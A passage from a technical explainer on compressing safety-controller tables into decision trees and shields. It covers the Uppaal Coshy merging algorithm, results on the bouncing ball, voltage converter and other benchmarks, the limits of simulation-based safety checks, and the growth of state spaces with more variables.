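Small trees can also reveal facts that are hard to see in a large table. The tree for the ten-room building tests the temperature in only two rooms, so the other eight don't need sensors. In the cruise-control study, the tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away, which exposed a mistake in the model. Both the table and the tree compressed from it were correct for the faulty model, but such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model's equations.

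### Newer tools and their limits

In 2026, Kinská and colleagues extended this line of tools to allow a small, chosen loss in exchange for a smaller tree, which they recheck with Storm. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, compress exactly, keeping all the safe actions. Their algorithm starts from a single cell and extends it in one direction at a time, as long as all the cells inside allow the same actions and the result is still a box. It then continues with the remaining cells and turns the boxes into a tree.

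| System | Cells | Boxes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

Half of the bouncing ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, so they were easy to merge.

The tables, however, are not proved safe. The tool simulates the system from a few points in each cell to find which cells can follow it. For the bouncing ball, it uses nine points per cell and one simulation for each action. It can therefore miss a dangerous transition, and exact compression preserves that error.

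Brorholt and colleagues checked the results with 10,000 random runs per system and found no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 0.05% with 99% confidence. (One table in the paper gives only "at least 99.47%" safety, probably a misprint for 99.947%.) The CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would have passed such a test more than 99.8% of the time.

A tree of allowed actions can also serve as a shield, which restricts another controller to safe actions. Brorholt and colleagues trained a controller to hit the bouncing ball as rarely as possible. Without a shield, it learned never to hit the ball, and the ball stopped bouncing in every run. With the shield, it hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never stopped in 10,000 runs. A shield would let an engineer keep using a tree that fails verification. But as König and colleagues point out, the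 shield must be proved safe and must stay in place while the system runs.

Synthesis is practical mainly for systems with few variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The bouncing ball has only two continuous variables, which the tool divides into 1,300 and 550 intervals. Four variables at the same resolution would give about 500 billion cells.

A better choice of variables can help. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its position and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough, and merging reduced these to 79 boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that converting such reduced tables into trees shrinks them by another factor of ten to a hundred. But someone has to find the right variables for each system.

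If no table is available, one can also search for a good tree directly. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) does this for systems whose equations are unknown. A proof requires equations, so an engineer who wants a guarantee still needs a model of the plant and has to verify the finished tree against it.
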